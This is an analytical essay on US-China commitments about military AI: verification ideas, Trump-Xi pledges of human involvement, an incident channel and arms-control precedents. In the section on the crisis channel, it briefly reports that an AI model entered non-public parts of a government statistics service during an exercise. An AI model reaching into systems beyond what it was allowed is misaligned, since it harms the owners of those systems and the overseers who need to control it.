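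Daley supports this argument with the history of nuclear and biological arms control, because there is no AI agreement to test it on. The argument will apply more strongly to some tools than to others. Cankaya and colleagues' device would let the Prover see everything that the Verifier receives, which should ease fears of spying. Kimpson's sensor could increase those fears, because the Verifier can rely on it only after supervising work on the Prover's own chips.

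Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley notes that this does not show a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Such safeguards also would not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

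Daley suggests that experts test possible ways of cheating before a dispute begins, to make it harder for opponents to exaggerate the remaining doubt. The experts would agree in advance on which threats to consider, disclose their funding, have others repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping the most sensitive methods secret. The agreement should also set out a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with penalties that start at extra inspections and can rise to a loss of market access. Daley expects these steps to slow the cycle of suspicion, but not to end it.

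The two countries could begin joint testing before they negotiate a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades on methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The American think tank IFP similarly recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It isn't clear who would do the work. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis reports in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) that no US institution is clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models, and that China also lacks a body with clear authority to assess their risks.

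## Pledges that come without verification

By early December 2026 the United States and China had made declaratory commitments on AI, which are public pledges with no agreed way to check them. They had also begun to set up confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps, such as hotlines, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other. They had agreed to none of the inspections or monitoring that researchers have proposed for AI.

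### From nuclear weapons to "major" operations

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first pledge on 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a CNAS commentary by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler.

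Official talks on AI had already lapsed by then. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last round was in May 2024. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

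The US and China announced their AI dialogue in Washington in September 2026 under two different names. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and also announced a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use it. The difference is probably harmless, but it shows that the governments issued parallel statements rather than one agreed document. They also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their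 armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The broadest pledge came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

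The Chinese account doesn't confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article doesn't mention military operations. Such accounts are selective, so the omission doesn't show that Xi disagreed. But the specific pledge is public only in American descriptions, and neither government has published a joint text. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

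It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to give a date and referred the question to other authorities, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. There was still no separate date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No report of a session seems to have appeared by early December. The September statements promised only an "exchange", so the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

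### What the words leave open

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. On a plain reading, these rules would allow different things.

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
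|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finds and sinks one patrol boat unaided | Forbidden | Depends on whether one boat is "major" | Depends on whether one boat is "major" |
| A general orders a campaign, and AI then chooses and strikes the targets | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| AI proposes a target and an officer approves it within a second | Depends on what "involved" means | Depends on what "autonomous" means | Allowed if a human launched the operation |

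Neither government has said whether "major" refers to the number of weapons, the likely deaths or the importance of the target. Sinking one patrol boat is a small action, but it could start a large war if the US or Chinese navy did it to the other. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 statement. An officer who switches on a system in the morning is involved in whatever it does that afternoon. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed treaty would demand much more, requiring a person to select every target.

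The nuclear pledge uses the stronger word, "control", but applies it only to the decision to use the weapons. AI could still interpret the sensor data that warns of an attack, estimate the attack's size and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on that advice would formally be in control.

An outsider would struggle to detect even a clear violation. The relevant software runs on closed networks inside command posts. Nuclear powers almost never use their nuclear weapons, so there is no record of behaviour to study, and an exercise in which officers give the orders does not rule out an automatic mode for wartime. Each side also has a strong reason to hide its procedures, because a rival that knew them could plan a first strike around them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and the Western public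 learned of it only in the early 1990s. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to send the final order, so even Perimeter might have passed a test of human involvement.

### Why a state might keep the pledge anyway

A government may want people in charge of its weapons for its own safety. A simple model shows when that motive is enough. Suppose that removing humans makes a force faster, and that this speed is worth *b*₀ if the rival keeps humans in charge and a larger amount, *b*₁, if the rival has automated. Let *c* be the expected cost of accidents caused by automation, and *q* the probability, in the state's own estimate, that its rival has automated. The state keeps humans in charge if

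c > (1 − q)b₀ + qb₁

If *c* is larger than *b*₁, the state keeps humans in charge whatever its rival does, and verification is unnecessary. If *c* is smaller than *b*₀, the state automates whatever its rival does, and its pledge is worthless. The rival's behaviour matters only when *c* is between *b*₀ and *b*₁. If *b*₀ is 2, *b*₁ is 10 and *c* is 5, the state keeps humans in charge as long as it puts the chance that its rival has automated below 37.5%. A pledge could help in this middle range, but only if the other side believes it.

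Nuclear launch decisions probably belong in the first group. A mistaken launch would be catastrophic, and a country whose submarines could survive a first strike gains little by responding a few minutes sooner. A warship's defence against a swarm of drones is different, because an accident would usually do less harm and the ship could be lost if a human reacts too slowly. Pledges of human control are therefore easiest to believe when a country would have kept humans in control anyway.

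Chinese sources suggest that China shares this concern for safety. In a 2021 position paper quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. An article on China-US Focus, a website about US-China relations, says that military AI has shortcomings that could undermine performance on the battlefield. Lonergan adds that Beijing also considers AI a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. A party determined to control its army has a further reason to leave decisions to people. However, public statements are weak evidence of what an army does, and China's armed forces have their own reasons to want speed.

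A pledge can also have effects inside the government that makes it. Officials who oppose an automated system can cite their president's words, and planners can turn the pledge into orders, but a pledge without details gives them little to apply. Stokes and Remler want experts from both countries to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in concrete terms, and want to extend the talks to conventional weapons. The US already has principles for the ethical use of military AI. These helped shape an international framework that it launched in 2023 and that 54 other countries now support. Stokes and Remler suggest that Trump and Xi update the principles and tell their armed forces to work out the details.

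### What a channel could do in a crisis

The dialogue and the incident channel serve a different purpose from the pledges. Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and channel are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power or provide any means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan would judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, they can succeed without inspectors. The Shenzhen pledge fits less well as a confidence-building measure, because it claims to restrain what armies do.

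Stokes and Remler say talks could help if, for example, an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's autonomous drone ship collided with one from the other. The injured side would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A prompt message that the event was an accident would help, though the sender could be lying. The receiver could partly test the message by watching what the sender did next, since a state that had made a mistake would presumably stop the attack or recall its ships.

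The channel needs rules before it can do this. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The article also says that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, it is unclear whether Washington would have to report it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

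*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to go beyond alerts, with the two sides also exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". China's summary of the September agreement did not mention these topics. Daley proposes that governments declare their large training runs, but neither government has offered to do so, so each would still learn only what the other chose to tell it.

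### Earlier agreements without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one precedent for a pledge without inspections. The 2022 CNAS study notes that it had no verification provision. Two US-Soviet agreements of 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) accord and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, relied on national technical means, such as satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Some restraint was tacit. Both superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, for example, but neither deployed them widely.

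These cases show that rivals can do without inspectors when they have other evidence of compliance. Warships, missile silos and weapons tests in orbit were all visible from outside, but nobody can photograph how much of a targeting decision a person made. The older cases are therefore most useful as precedents for limits on visible behaviour, such as how a drone ship acts near other vessels.

Poison gas may be a closer comparison, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not owning it. It had no verification system either. In the Second World War the main European powers kept large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason, since soldiers who had been gassed would know it and their side could respond in kind. Italy had used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not respond in kind. A pledge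 of human involvement lacks this protection, because the victim of a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer approved it unless the attacker has kept sealed records of its decisions and agrees to open them.

### Would the pledges bind only one side?

Sceptics in the United States doubt that China would keep its word, and they can point to a 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama. Both pledged that their governments would not carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal commercial secrets. Stokes and Remler, who favour talks, concede that Beijing has a "poor record" on such commitments and cite the 2015 agreement, though they do not set out the evidence. That evidence is somewhat mixed. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions around the time of the agreement, although the decline seems to have begun earlier, and by 2018 American officials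 were accusing China of violating the agreement.

The 2015 deal on hacking may make pledges about military AI look easier to check than they are. Outsiders could argue about compliance with that deal only because hackers leave traces on their victims' computers, which private companies can study and sometimes link to a government. An army that let AI make its decisions would leave no such traces on anyone else's machines.

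Sceptics also fear that an agreement would restrain the United States more than China. This is plausible even if both make the same promise, because American journalists, courts and members of Congress can expose a breach, while China's government faces much less scrutiny at home. Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting new limits on what its forces can do. They answer critics who think talks encourage accommodation by arguing that diplomacy can also deliver firm warnings about how Washington would respond to particular acts.

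The reply is fairly convincing on the drawbacks of a pledge, since a promise to follow existing policy concedes little. It is less convincing on the benefits, because it gives no reason to expect China to comply. It would also be weaker if the two sides adopted the broadest of Bessent's wordings, which could rule out automated defences that the US Navy wants. Trump has shown some of the sceptics' caution. In September he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

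### Proposals from both countries

Chinese analysts mostly defend the talks as practical steps between countries that do not trust each other. Xiao argues that the two countries should cooperate on safety while they compete. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The hope is that such contacts will survive a quarrel between the two presidents.

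Scholars from both countries have also worked on proposals together. *Advancing human control of military AI*, which the American think tank Brookings published in 2026, has a US and a Chinese author and discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. An essay in *Steps toward AI Governance*, an earlier Brookings exchange, separates measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm to civilians if one happens. The first kind can range from mutual statements to binding agreements. The second kind has an advantage when trust is low, because a state can benefit from its own preparations even if its rival breaks its promises.

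Choosing which risks to address first is harder. Xiao replies in that exchange that confidence-building between the two countries depends on getting past the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao also quotes the American scholar Melanie Sisson, who admits that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is. Without such estimates, the two governments will find it difficult to agree on priorities, or to tell later whether a pledge or a hotline made a crisis less likely.
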